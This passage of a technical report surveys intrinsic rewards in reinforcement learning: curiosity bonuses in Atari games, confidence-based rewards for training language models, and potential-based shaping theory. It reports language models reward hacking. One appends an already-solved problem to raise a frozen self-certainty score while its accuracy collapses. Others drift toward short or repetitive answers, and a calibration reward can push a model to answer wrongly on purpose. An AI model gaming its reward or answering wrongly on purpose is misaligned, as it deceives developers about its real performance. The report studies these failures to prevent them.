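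Schmidhuber had tested the same principle in 1991, in a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent concentrated on states where it could still learn. The idea then proved hard to scale. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. The 2025 method needs comparatively little computation, but an agent still earns reward for getting better at predicting something irrelevant. If a television showed a long, learnable film instead of static, such an agent could keep watching until it had learned the film.

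### Danger, and bonuses that fade at the wrong time

Once the RND agent in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began to interact with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations are hard to reach, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and keep earning a bonus. The agent's curiosity return continues past the end of a game, so dying sets the agent back only by the time it takes to replay the familiar opening. The task return, by contrast, stops at the end of a game, because otherwise the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose, and repeat.

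Nearby novelty can also distract an agent from a distant goal. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. The last two doors stand together in front of the final room. To reach that room, the agent must leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would bring an immediate reward. The bonus for saving the keys was too small, and the agent rarely tried saving them.

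A count bonus does fade, but it can take a long time. Suppose the task pays 0.05 per step and β = 1. The bonus in a state falls to 0.05 only after 400 visits. In a maze of 2,176 positions, the size of one in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, 400 visits to each take about 870,000 steps. Over that time an agent may do well to keep touring the maze instead of doing its task. Zheng and colleagues' learned reward stopped encouraging exploration once the agent had found the goal, but a fixed formula has no such information. (A designer can also convert a bonus to a form that leaves the best policies unchanged, or constrain its weight.)

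If the bonus runs out too early, the agent can lose skills it already had. Pathak and colleagues trained a Mario agent on the first level with curiosity alone and then moved it to the third, where it covered an average distance of 319. After further curiosity-only training on the third level, it covered only 98. The agent could not get past a difficult point, and everything before that point was already familiar, so it had almost no reward left to learn from and its policy slowly degraded.

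### Across sixty Atari games

For years, researchers developed exploration bonuses mainly on Montezuma's Revenge. Ali Taïga and colleagues asked whether the gains carried over to other games. They added each of four bonuses separately to Rainbow, an agent that learns action values, and compared the results with a version that had no bonus and explored only by occasionally acting at random. The bonuses were two kinds of pseudo-count, Pathak and colleagues' prediction error, and RND. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and then trained agents on 60 games for 200 million frames each.

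Every bonus helped on Montezuma's Revenge. Rainbow scored 780 with random actions alone, 2,796 with prediction error, and between 4,652 and 5,199 with the other bonuses. On the other hard games with rare rewards, the bonuses made no visible difference or lowered the score. Across the full set, gains on a few games came with roughly equal losses on others. In the easy game Up'n Down, the score fell from 38,976 to 22,559 with RND and to 14,959 with one of the pseudo-counts. The same pseudo-count raised the Seaquest score from 16,045 to 27,028.

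These results seem to conflict with the original RND paper, which added the bonus to PPO, an agent that adjusts its policy directly. On six hard games the scores were:

| Game | PPO | PPO with RND | Rainbow | Rainbow with RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 1,999 | 1,246 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 780 | 5,199 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | −5 | −2 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 26,039 | 19,422 |
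| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 1,793 | 1,684 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,592 | 1,555 |

The PPO agents trained for about ten times as many frames and used extra techniques, so the fair comparison is within each pair. In Venture and Private Eye, the bonus raised PPO's score from almost nothing to a good one, but it did not help Rainbow, which already scored well. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may not need the bonus because it stores its experience and replays important moments more often, which lets it learn from a rare success without seeking it out again. This fits Sorg and colleagues' view that a separate reward compensates for an agent's limits, so a bonus that achieves training preservation with one agent may fail with a better one.

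Poor tuning explains only part of the bonuses' weak results. When Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned two of the bonuses on five other games, including Pong and Breakout, scores rose on those five, but the bonuses still had little value elsewhere. On the hard games, training for a billion frames helped only RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

NoisyNets, the exploration method of the original Rainbow, was the only method that improved results across the whole set. It adds random noise to the agent's network and doesn't change the reward. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), attributes this consistency to NoisyNets optimizing the game's true reward rather than a proxy.

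### Curiosity bonuses for language models

A language model trained on maths problems also has a sparse reward, because the reward usually depends only on the final answer. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists novelty and curiosity bonuses among five strategies for exploration, alongside tree search and a gradual increase in difficulty.

The older formulas don't transfer easily. According to *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), there are too many possible answers to count, while prediction error and RND require extra networks that are awkward to run at this scale. It uses an elliptical bonus instead, computed from the language model's internal representation of an answer. The standard form is

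$$b = \sqrt{\phi^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j \phi_j \phi_j^\top,$$

where φ represents the new answer, the $\phi_j$ represent earlier ones, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. If φ has length 1 and n earlier answers had the same representation, with all others at right angles to it, the bonus is $1/\sqrt{n+\lambda}$. This is nearly the count bonus again, except that it counts similar answers instead of identical ones.

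Training a model on accuracy alone tends to narrow what it tries, and its performance can level off or even decline. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped term, based on the model's uncertainty about its next word, to the signal that reinforces each step. Training therefore strengthens successful steps more where the model was unsure. The learning step treats the term as a fixed number, so the term does not directly push the model to become less certain. Accuracy improved substantially, even when the model could make many attempts at each problem. By the designer's score, this is training preservation, in a setting where a program can check the answers.

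*CDE* (2025) rewards answers to which the model assigns low probability. The bonus B is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens (words or word fragments), where p is the probability the model gave each token. B is 0.11 if every p is 0.9 and 0.69 if every p is 0.5. The method multiplies B by a factor α and caps the result at |r|/κ, where r is the ordinary reward for the answer and κ is a constant. If wrong answers earn r = 0, the cap is 0 and they get no bonus, however unlikely they are.

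The cap keeps the reward for every correct answer above the reward for any wrong one, but it doesn't fully preserve the optimum. Suppose κ = 4, α = 1, and a familiar method is always right while an unfamiliar one is right 90% of the time. If the familiar method's words all have p = 0.9, it earns 1 + 0.11 = 1.11. If the unfamiliar method's words have p = 0.5, its bonus reaches the cap and it earns 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.13 on average, so training at first favours the less reliable method. Its bonus shrinks as it becomes more familiar, and if its words also reached p = 0.9, it would average only about 0.99.

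## Language models rewarded for their own confidence

The curiosity bonuses for language models still rely on a program that can check answers, which many tasks lack. Someone has to write a reference answer for each maths problem and a set of tests for each coding task, and few large software projects have complete tests. If models come to outperform experts, people may not be able to supply reliable answers. Since 2025, researchers have therefore tried to train language models without answer keys by rewarding them for confidence, whereas curiosity bonuses reward uncertainty.

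The signal takes almost no extra computation to obtain, because a language model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary each time it writes a token. A person fixes the formula that turns these probabilities into a reward, but the reward is still learned because the probabilities come from the model's trained parameters. Unlike the formulas that DERL's proposer composes, this formula is not selected by its score on held-back tasks, because the method has no outer loop.

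### Five measures of confidence

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these rewards. In the table, $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token v at step t, $y_t$ is the token the model wrote, T is the length of the answer and V is the size of the vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $-\frac{1}{TV}\sum_t\sum_v \log\big(V\,p_t(v)\big)$ | Probabilities far from equal |
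| Token-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$ | Probability concentrated on few tokens |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | Tokens that are likely on average |
| Answer probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | An answer that is likely as a whole |
| Majority voting | 1 if the final answer is the most common among several samples, otherwise 0 | Agreement between samples |

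Suppose the vocabulary has three words, and at one step the model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The token-level reward for that step is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.1 = −0.64, and self-certainty is −(log 2.4 + 2 log 0.3)/3 = 0.51. If the three words were equally likely, the token-level reward would be −1.10 and self-certainty would be 0, the lowest possible value for each.

The measures can also move in opposite directions. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, the token-level reward falls to −0.74 because two tokens are almost equally likely, while self-certainty rises to 0.91 because the third has almost no probability. In a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, self-certainty depends largely on how close to zero the model puts the probabilities of tokens it would hardly ever use.

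The model writes several answers to each question, and training adjusts each answer's reward using the group's average and standard deviation, as DERL does with its formulas.

### Why confidence can stand in for correctness

A model's most likely answer might be right on 60 of 100 math problems. If the model answers correctly half the time on those 60 and 20% of the time on the other 40, one attempt at each problem yields 38 right answers on average. Training it to always give its most likely answer raises its score to 60 without teaching it any new mathematics. The same training can also lower a model's score. If a second model's most likely answer is right on only 30 problems, and it answers correctly half the time on those and 30% of the time on the rest, its average score falls from 36 to 30.

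He and colleagues work out this sharpening for majority voting. Let p be the current probability of the majority answer, and let β weight a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The best policy for that round gives the majority answer probability

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With β = 1, a probability of 0.4 becomes 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Each round of real training moves the probability only part of this distance. But if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely, its probability tends to 1 whether or not the answer is right.

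According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), entropy rewards help only when the model already gives good solutions a useful share of probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the task. Overconfidence alone does little harm, because training subtracts the average score of the answers to each question. Right answers must still score higher than wrong ones on the same question. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* that a confidence measure can separate right answers from wrong ones well while being poorly calibrated overall, or be well calibrated overall but separate them poorly.

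The correlation varies by task even before any training. In *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models answer each question many times and kept the answer with the highest self-certainty. For Qwen3-14B, this raised accuracy from 77.2% to 79.5% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, but lowered it from 25.9% to 18.0% on a benchmark for tool-using agents.

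### The gains of 2025

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with it on 7,500 maths problems and tested the model on maths and code. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training reward | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval (code) |
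|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

On maths, models rewarded for self-certainty score two to three points lower than models rewarded for matching the answer key, so self-certainty narrowly misses training preservation. On code they score higher, which counts as preservation under shift. Some of the gains in these experiments have little to do with reasoning. A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

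*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied majority voting to the test questions themselves, without their answers. The model answered each question 64 times, and its most common answer was treated as correct. On AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

A vote can pick the wrong answer and still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten attempts give 3 three times, 7 once and six other numbers once each. The vote picks 3, so training wrongly rewards three attempts and fails to reward the one that was right. The other six correctly get no reward. At the start of training on AIME, the vote was right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of rewards were correct. The 92% figure overstates how well the method works, because most rewards can be correct even when the only answer that training reinforces is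 wrong, as in the example.

On another set of competition problems, a smaller model's average accuracy per attempt after training was over 20 points higher than the accuracy of its majority vote before training. If training had only made the model give its initial majority answers more often, its accuracy could at most have matched that earlier vote, so practice on some problems must have changed the majority answer on others.

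The gains depended on what the model already knew. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, training added 45 points on the easiest of the five difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

### Why the link breaks

Unlike a fixed answer key, a confidence score depends on the parameters that training adjusts, so training can raise it by improving the answers or by doing anything else that makes the text more predictable. For example, majority voting rewards a model for matching the most common of its own sampled answers, so a model that replied "7" to every question would earn the full reward. A model can therefore be optimal under this reward without being optimal under the designer's objective.

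Early in training, differences in confidence between answers to the same question partly reflect which answers are right. As training raises all the confidence scores, the differences tied to correctness shrink, and length or wording accounts for more of the variation that remains. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales these small differences up to the size of the earlier, more informative ones.

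Freezing the scorer doesn't solve the problem. Zhao, Kang and colleagues tried taking self-certainty from a fixed copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained had learned to append an already-solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. A scorer that changed along with the model avoided this trick, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that it prevents reward hacking. Longer tests in 2026 showed that it, too, could decline. (Some of the same researchers took part in those tests: Zuo in the maths study and Xuandong Zhao in the one on code.)

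### Slow decline, short answers and repetition

He and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training with majority voting as the reward matched or beat training on correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy on competition problems fell. Changing the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of answers per problem or the penalty for moving away from the original policy affected when the decline began, but it happened under nearly every setting. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data.

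The five rewards failed in three ways:

- Self-certainty and majority voting declined slowly and did not collapse during the first pass through the data.
- Answer probability led to ever shorter answers. If every token has probability 0.8, a two-token answer earns 0.64 and a ten-token answer only 0.11.
- Both entropy rewards led to repetition. Two tokens at 0.8 average −0.22 on the trajectory-level measure, but adding eight predictable tokens at 0.99 brings the average up to −0.05.

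He and colleagues suggest that averaging the log-probability over an answer's length would probably remove the bias toward short answers. But that average is the trajectory-level reward, so the change may lead to repetitive answers instead.

They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with the trajectory-level reward. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether or not that answer was right. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. Training on six other problems corrected the model's answers to two problems it was not training on, even though the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong on those six. The two corrected problems were favourable cases because their highest-reward answers were usually right.

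### When the gains last

According to He and colleagues, how long the gains last depends more on the starting model than on the training settings. With majority voting, almost none of the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards were correct by step 200, while a version already trained on reasoning examples still had more than 80% correct. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from later training with an answer key, so a short training run without the key could help a developer choose a model.

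Stability also depends on the amount of training data. In runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more did not. With 32 problems, the model moved only about half as far from its original policy as with 512, which suggests that it memorised a few answers without changing its general behaviour. Accuracy on other problems improved even when nearly all 32 majority answers were wrong, so the improvement cannot have come from the answers themselves. He and colleagues cite an earlier explanation that early gains come from learning the right output format.

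### Confidence in code

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. They left out majority voting, because two correct programs can look different, and replaced answer probability with the gap between the two most likely tokens at each step. They rewarded a fifth agent for writing programs that passed tests.

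On LiveCodeBench, the test-based reward reached 15.4% at step 100. Token-level entropy peaked at 16.6% at step 30 and then declined. Self-certainty, one of the two rewards that held up best in the maths study, fell furthest, to 9.3% by step 200. Under the confidence rewards, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, though in some settings they grew to the length limit. Answers under the test-based reward were about 5,300 tokens long. Confidence rose for both correct and incorrect programs, which narrowed the gap in confidence between them.

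On this model, training on confidence did no better than training on a random reward. In a version of the experiment with longer answers, the random reward led to a score of 15.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 14.5% for the best confidence reward and 18.5% for the test-based reward.

Qwen3-4B was an exception, reaching 41.5% with self-certainty compared with 34.6% with test-based training. The lead lasted until the run ended at step 105, but the two rewards performed equally well on a newer set of problems. Jin and colleagues attribute the result to the model's greater capacity, but a 7-billion-parameter coding model did not benefit in the same way. If Qwen3-4B's confidence was a better guide to correctness before training, that would explain both results and fit the maths study.

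### Stopping early, training on less and adding a check

Early stopping captures the gains only if the developer knows when to stop. The peaks in the code study came between steps 20 and 70, depending on the reward and settings. Under aggressive settings, the seven models in the maths study collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. He and colleagues' collapse measure tracks the share of rewards that are correct, which requires true answers to compute, although they describe the measure as needing no answer key. A small set of marked problems would be enough, and would take far less work than marking all the training data.

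Training on little data suits a model that has to adapt to one set of questions. He and colleagues trained with majority voting on 40 competition problems and saw no collapse. When Jin and colleagues trained with their confidence rewards on 279 programming problems, performance still declined, though later. With self-certainty as the reward, it fell from 16% to 10%.

Other researchers have tried to make the votes more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions and also uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most such methods still depend on how often an answer appears, which is a problem for questions with several right answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. Drawing more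 samples reduces the role of chance in a vote, but if the model favours a wrong answer, the votes alone generally cannot reveal it.

A developer can also add a verifiable reward. When Jin and colleagues trained a model with self-certainty for 50 steps and then switched to tests, it scored 15.1%, about the same as with tests from the start. Switching after 105 steps gave only 12.0%. A short warm-up on self-certainty may therefore save some test-writing, but it did not produce a better model. Zhao, Kang and colleagues propose adding the two rewards or alternating between them, though neither group tested a mixture.

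Tan, Lin and Motani (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that a model rewarded for both correct answers and accurately stated confidence may learn to answer wrongly on purpose, even when the correct answer to every question is known. Suppose a right answer earns 0.3, and the model loses the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If it has a 60% chance of being right and says so, it averages 0.18 − 0.24 = −0.06. If it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states zero confidence, it earns 0. Raising the reward for a right answer to 1 removes the incentive to answer wrongly.

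He and colleagues also tested a reward based on the model's checks of its own solutions instead of its confidence. They used the number puzzle Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, so checking a solution is much easier than finding one. This reward worked better than the trajectory-level reward. Around step 200 the model began to exploit its own judgements, but their accuracy recovered and the share of puzzles it actually solved kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base model learned with only one.

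## Added rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

An agent starts at A and can step to B. From B it can go back to A or finish, and finishing ends the task and pays 4. The designer's objective counts only that payment. To encourage progress, a programmer adds a bonus of 1 for each step from A to B and charges nothing for the way back. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing straight away is now worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Going back and forth forever is worth

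$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.81} \approx 5.26,$$

so the best policy under the new reward never finishes. As Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts, Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998. They rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for driving towards a goal and did not penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

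The agent gains nothing from looping if it has to give the bonus back when it leaves B. Suppose each state has a score, called its potential, which is 0 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for the end. On each step, the bonus is the discounted potential of the state the agent enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves. Stepping from A to B still earns 0.9 × 1.11 − 0 = 1, but leaving B loses 1.11, whether the agent returns to A or finishes. A round trip is then worth 1 − 0.9 × 1.11 = 0, and finishing is worth 1 + 0.9 × (4 − 1.11) = 3.6, the same as without a bonus.

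### The theorem and its proof

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this works for any choice of potentials. Write Φ(s) for the potential of state s. Potential-based shaping adds to the designer's reward the term

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

and the theorem states that a policy is optimal with the added term if and only if it is optimal without it. In this report's vocabulary, that is optimum preservation.

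To prove it, add up the discounted shaping rewards along any path of T steps:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each state in the middle of the path adds its discounted potential on arrival and subtracts the same amount on departure, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the potentials are bounded, the last state's term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, shrinks to zero as the path gets longer, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The value of every action in state s therefore falls by the same Φ(s), and the actions keep their order. Klassen points out that this holds for every policy, not just the best one, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy's regret, meaning how much less it earns than the best policy, is the same with or without shaping.

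In tasks that end, the potential of the final state must also be zero, a condition Grześ added in 2017, because the agent can influence where an episode ends. Suppose B had another exit with a reward of only 3, leading to an end state with a potential of 2. Arriving there would add 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent would prefer this exit to the one with a reward of 4. In a task that went on forever, later shaping rewards would cancel the 1.8, but here the episode ends before they can.

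The potential form is also necessary, in a limited sense. Let e be an end state where the agent stays and receives nothing more. If F has the potential form and Φ(e) = 0, then F(s,e) = −Φ(s), so the bonuses for going straight to the end fix all the potentials. If F does not have this form, there must be two states for which

$$F(s,s') + \gamma F(s',e) \neq F(s,e).$$

Going to the end through s′ then brings a different total bonus from going there directly. If an environment offers both routes, and the one with the smaller bonus is better for the designer by half the difference in bonuses, the bonus reverses the agent's choice. In the example, if A also had a direct exit with a reward of 4.1, the designer would prefer it to the route through B, worth 3.6, but the original bonus raises the route through B to 4.6. With potentials, the two routes stay at 4.1 and 3.6.

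This argument works only if we can choose the environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* therefore qualifies the claim of necessity. No other form is safe in all environments, but another form may be harmless in a particular one. For instance, if finishing from B gave a reward of 10 instead of 4, the original bonus would do no damage, because looping would still be worth only 5.26.

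### The same effect from initial values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found a simpler way to get the same result with Q-learning, which is to add Φ(s) to the learner's initial estimates in each state s instead of giving it shaping rewards. If this learner has the same experiences as one that starts without the added Φ(s) but receives shaping rewards, both make the same updates.

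The first step of the example shows why. The shaped learner starts with estimates of 0. When it moves from A to B it receives a bonus of 1, so its error for A is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1. The other learner receives no bonus, but its estimates for B start at 1.11, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 1.11 − 0 = 1. By induction, the two tables always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect agents that choose by comparing actions. These include agents that always take the action with the highest estimate, those that sometimes act at random, and those that choose actions with probability proportional to an exponential of their estimated value.

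A potential can therefore slow learning just as bad initial values can. Wiewiora notes that an agent whose initial values are too low may take time exponential in the size of the problem to first find the goal. With optimistic initial values in a deterministic environment, it takes only polynomial time.

Even the ideal potential has this difficulty. If Φ(s) is the true optimal value of each state, every optimal action has a shaped value of 0 and every other action has less. An agent whose estimates all start at 0 cannot tell an optimal action from one it has never tried. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) demonstrates the problem on a 25-by-25 grid. Starting the estimates slightly below 0 solves it, because the estimate for the first optimal action the agent tries then rises above the rest. Lowering all the potentials by a small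 constant also solves it, although by the theorem this does not change which policies are best.

### Bonuses that change as the agent learns

The theorem covers a fixed reward that depends only on the current transition. Most curiosity rewards also depend on the agent's earlier experience and change as it learns. A count bonus gives 1 for the first visit to B, 0.71 for the second and 0.58 for the third, whereas a fixed function of the states A and B gives the same value every time the agent moves from A to B. Prediction error and RND depend on networks trained on the agent's whole history. Learned rewards also fall outside the theorem when they take the agent's lifetime history as input, as those of Zheng and colleagues do, or when an outer loop keeps adjusting them.

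Devlin and Kudenko took a step towards such rewards in 2012 by letting the potential change over time. At step k the agent receives

$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s).$$

The sum still collapses, because the potential the agent gains on arrival is the one it loses on its next departure. But the timing of changes matters. Suppose a designer halves the weight of the shaping reward just after the agent has stepped to B. The agent has received 1 and loses only half of 1.11, so the round trip gives it a net gain of 0.5. To avoid this, the designer has to apply the new weight when the agent arrives at B, which cuts the bonus to 0.5 as well. An agent that replays stored experience can make a similar mistake if it updates the arrival potential of an old step but not the departure potential.

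In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any reward for transitions into a changing potential. Behboudian and colleagues later proved that this method can alter the best policy, since it protects only the first action of a run. Their alternative, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), reduces the influence of the added reward to zero before training ends. The agent then finishes training on the designer's reward alone, so the added reward can help only before that point.

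*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) keeps the bonus throughout training but cancels it within each episode. The basic method, PBIM, subtracts all the episode's curiosity rewards on the last step, scaled up to make up for discounting. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, if the agent earns 1 on the first step and 0.5 on the second, and the third is the last, the method subtracts 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 = 1.79 on the third. The discounted total of the bonuses is then zero, whatever the agent did. A variant also subtracts the average bonus at each step, which leaves less to subtract at the end.

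Their more general method, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), can spread the repayment out:

$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,m_{t,i}\,F_i.$$

Here $m_{t,i}$ is the share of the bonus from step i that GRM cancels at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and no bonus may be cancelled before the agent receives it. If GRM cancels each bonus one step later, the original bonus in the loop example becomes the potential-based version, which is 1 on arrival at B and −1.11 on the next step. Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based reward is a special case of GRM.

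Both methods assume that episodes end and that later actions cannot change a bonus the agent has already earned. The second assumption rules out most rewards for "empowerment", which measure how much influence an agent's actions have over its future. In two small test worlds, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, the converted bonuses kept agents from settling on a poor policy. Agents also learned faster with some versions of GRM than with the unconverted bonus.

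A bonus can still help an agent learn even if a later penalty fully cancels it. Until the agent learns to expect the penalty, the bonus draws it to new places, where it may find the goal. Once its value estimates include the penalty, the bonus no longer draws it there.

### Correcting only the bonuses that do harm

In long episodes, cancelling an early bonus at the end can require a very large penalty. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a penalty of about 23,000 a thousand steps later. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PBIM, GRM and PIES on Montezuma's Revenge and found that none did better than plain RND.

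Their new method, ADOPS, relaxes a requirement that PBIM and GRM share, which is that the expected total of future bonuses must be the same for every action. ADOPS lets the totals differ as long as they do not change which actions are best. Let $V_E$ be the most the agent can earn by the designer's objective from its current state, and $Q_E$ what it earns if it first takes a given action and then acts as well as possible. Let $V_I$ be the most bonus it can collect while following a policy that is best for the designer. In the ideal version of the method, an action that is not the best may earn a bonus of at most

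$$V_E - Q_E + V_I - \gamma V_I(s') - \varepsilon,$$

where s′ is the next state and ε is a tiny positive number. If the original bonus is higher, ADOPS cuts it to this limit. A matching rule raises the bonus of a best action where necessary.

In the loop example, going back from B to A has $Q_E$ = 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24, compared with 4 for finishing. The limit is 4 − 3.24 + 0 − 0.9 × 1 − ε = −0.14 − ε. ADOPS therefore penalises the agent by just over 0.14 for going back, compared with 1.11 in the potential-based version, and lets it keep the bonus of 1 for reaching B. Finishing is worth 4.6, and looping forever is worth slightly less.

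That narrow margin is a disadvantage for an imperfect agent. With potential-based shaping, an agent that loops forever falls short of the best shaped return by 3.6, the same amount the designer loses. With the ideal form of ADOPS and ε = 0.01, it falls short by less than 0.05, so it has little incentive to stop looping. Both methods preserve the set of best policies, but ADOPS does not preserve the set of near-optimal ones.

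The agent doesn't know the optimal values during training, so in practice ADOPS uses the agent's current estimates of both kinds of return. Its guarantee therefore depends on training settling into a stable policy. But ADOPS doesn't require episodes or the assumption about later actions, and it outperformed RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

### Potentials over what the agent knows

Another way to bring curiosity under the theorem is to change what counts as a state. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, treat everything the agent has experienced so far as part of its state, along with its physical situation. The name stands for Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a model of a learner that starts out not knowing which environment it is in. A bonus that depends on history is then an ordinary function of the state, and its potential form is

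$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1}),$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step t.

One potential is the number of different places the agent has visited. With γ = 0.99, going from 10 places to 11 earns 0.99 × 11 − 10 = 0.89, while a step that finds nothing new earns −0.1. Such a potential can reflect the value of information, which Lidayan and colleagues define as the extra return an ideal learner can expect because of what it has found out. Learning that a section of a maze is empty has some value because the agent can stop searching there. Watching static on a television has none, even though the pictures are unpredictable.

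Lidayan and colleagues prove two results. The stronger one is for meta-learning, in which an outer process trains the learning algorithm itself over many environments. Shaping over histories leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged, including how it explores. The other result is for an ordinary agent in a single environment, and it also requires that the potential be bounded and never fall. If there are 50 places to visit, the agent eventually sees them all and then loses 0.5 on every step whatever it does, so the bonus can no longer favour one policy over another. Under such a scheme, a noisy television could not keep producing reward forever, and Lidayan and colleagues convert Pathak and colleagues' curiosity reward in this way. They tested the meta-learning result on a simple gambling problem, and in a continuous version of MountainCar their shaping improved exploration without leading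 the agent away from the task.

The second result holds only eventually. For any margin, there is a point in training after which the agent's policy is within that margin of the best, but the theorem doesn't specify when that point comes. If the environment is so large that the agent is still finding new places when training stops, the guarantee may never take effect.

### Which kinds of reward have a theorem

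*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classifies methods by the strongest result proved for each. The table shows a selection.

| How the added reward arises | Preservation result |
|---|---|
| Potential fixed in advance | Best policies unchanged |
| Potential taken from the agent's current value estimates | Best policies unchanged if the timing is right |
| Curiosity bonuses as usually applied (counts, prediction error, RND) | None |
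| Curiosity bonuses after conversion by PBIM or ADOPS | Best policies unchanged under each method's assumptions |
| Potential over the agent's knowledge | Best learning algorithm unchanged; ordinary policies near-optimal eventually |
| Prior beliefs about reward that fade as evidence builds up | Best policy recovered in the limit |
| Rewards adjusted in two loops (LIRPG, BARFI) | None |
| Reward code written by a language model and selected by score (Eureka) | None |

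These results concern the form of the reward. They do not show that a large neural network trained on it will find the best policy.

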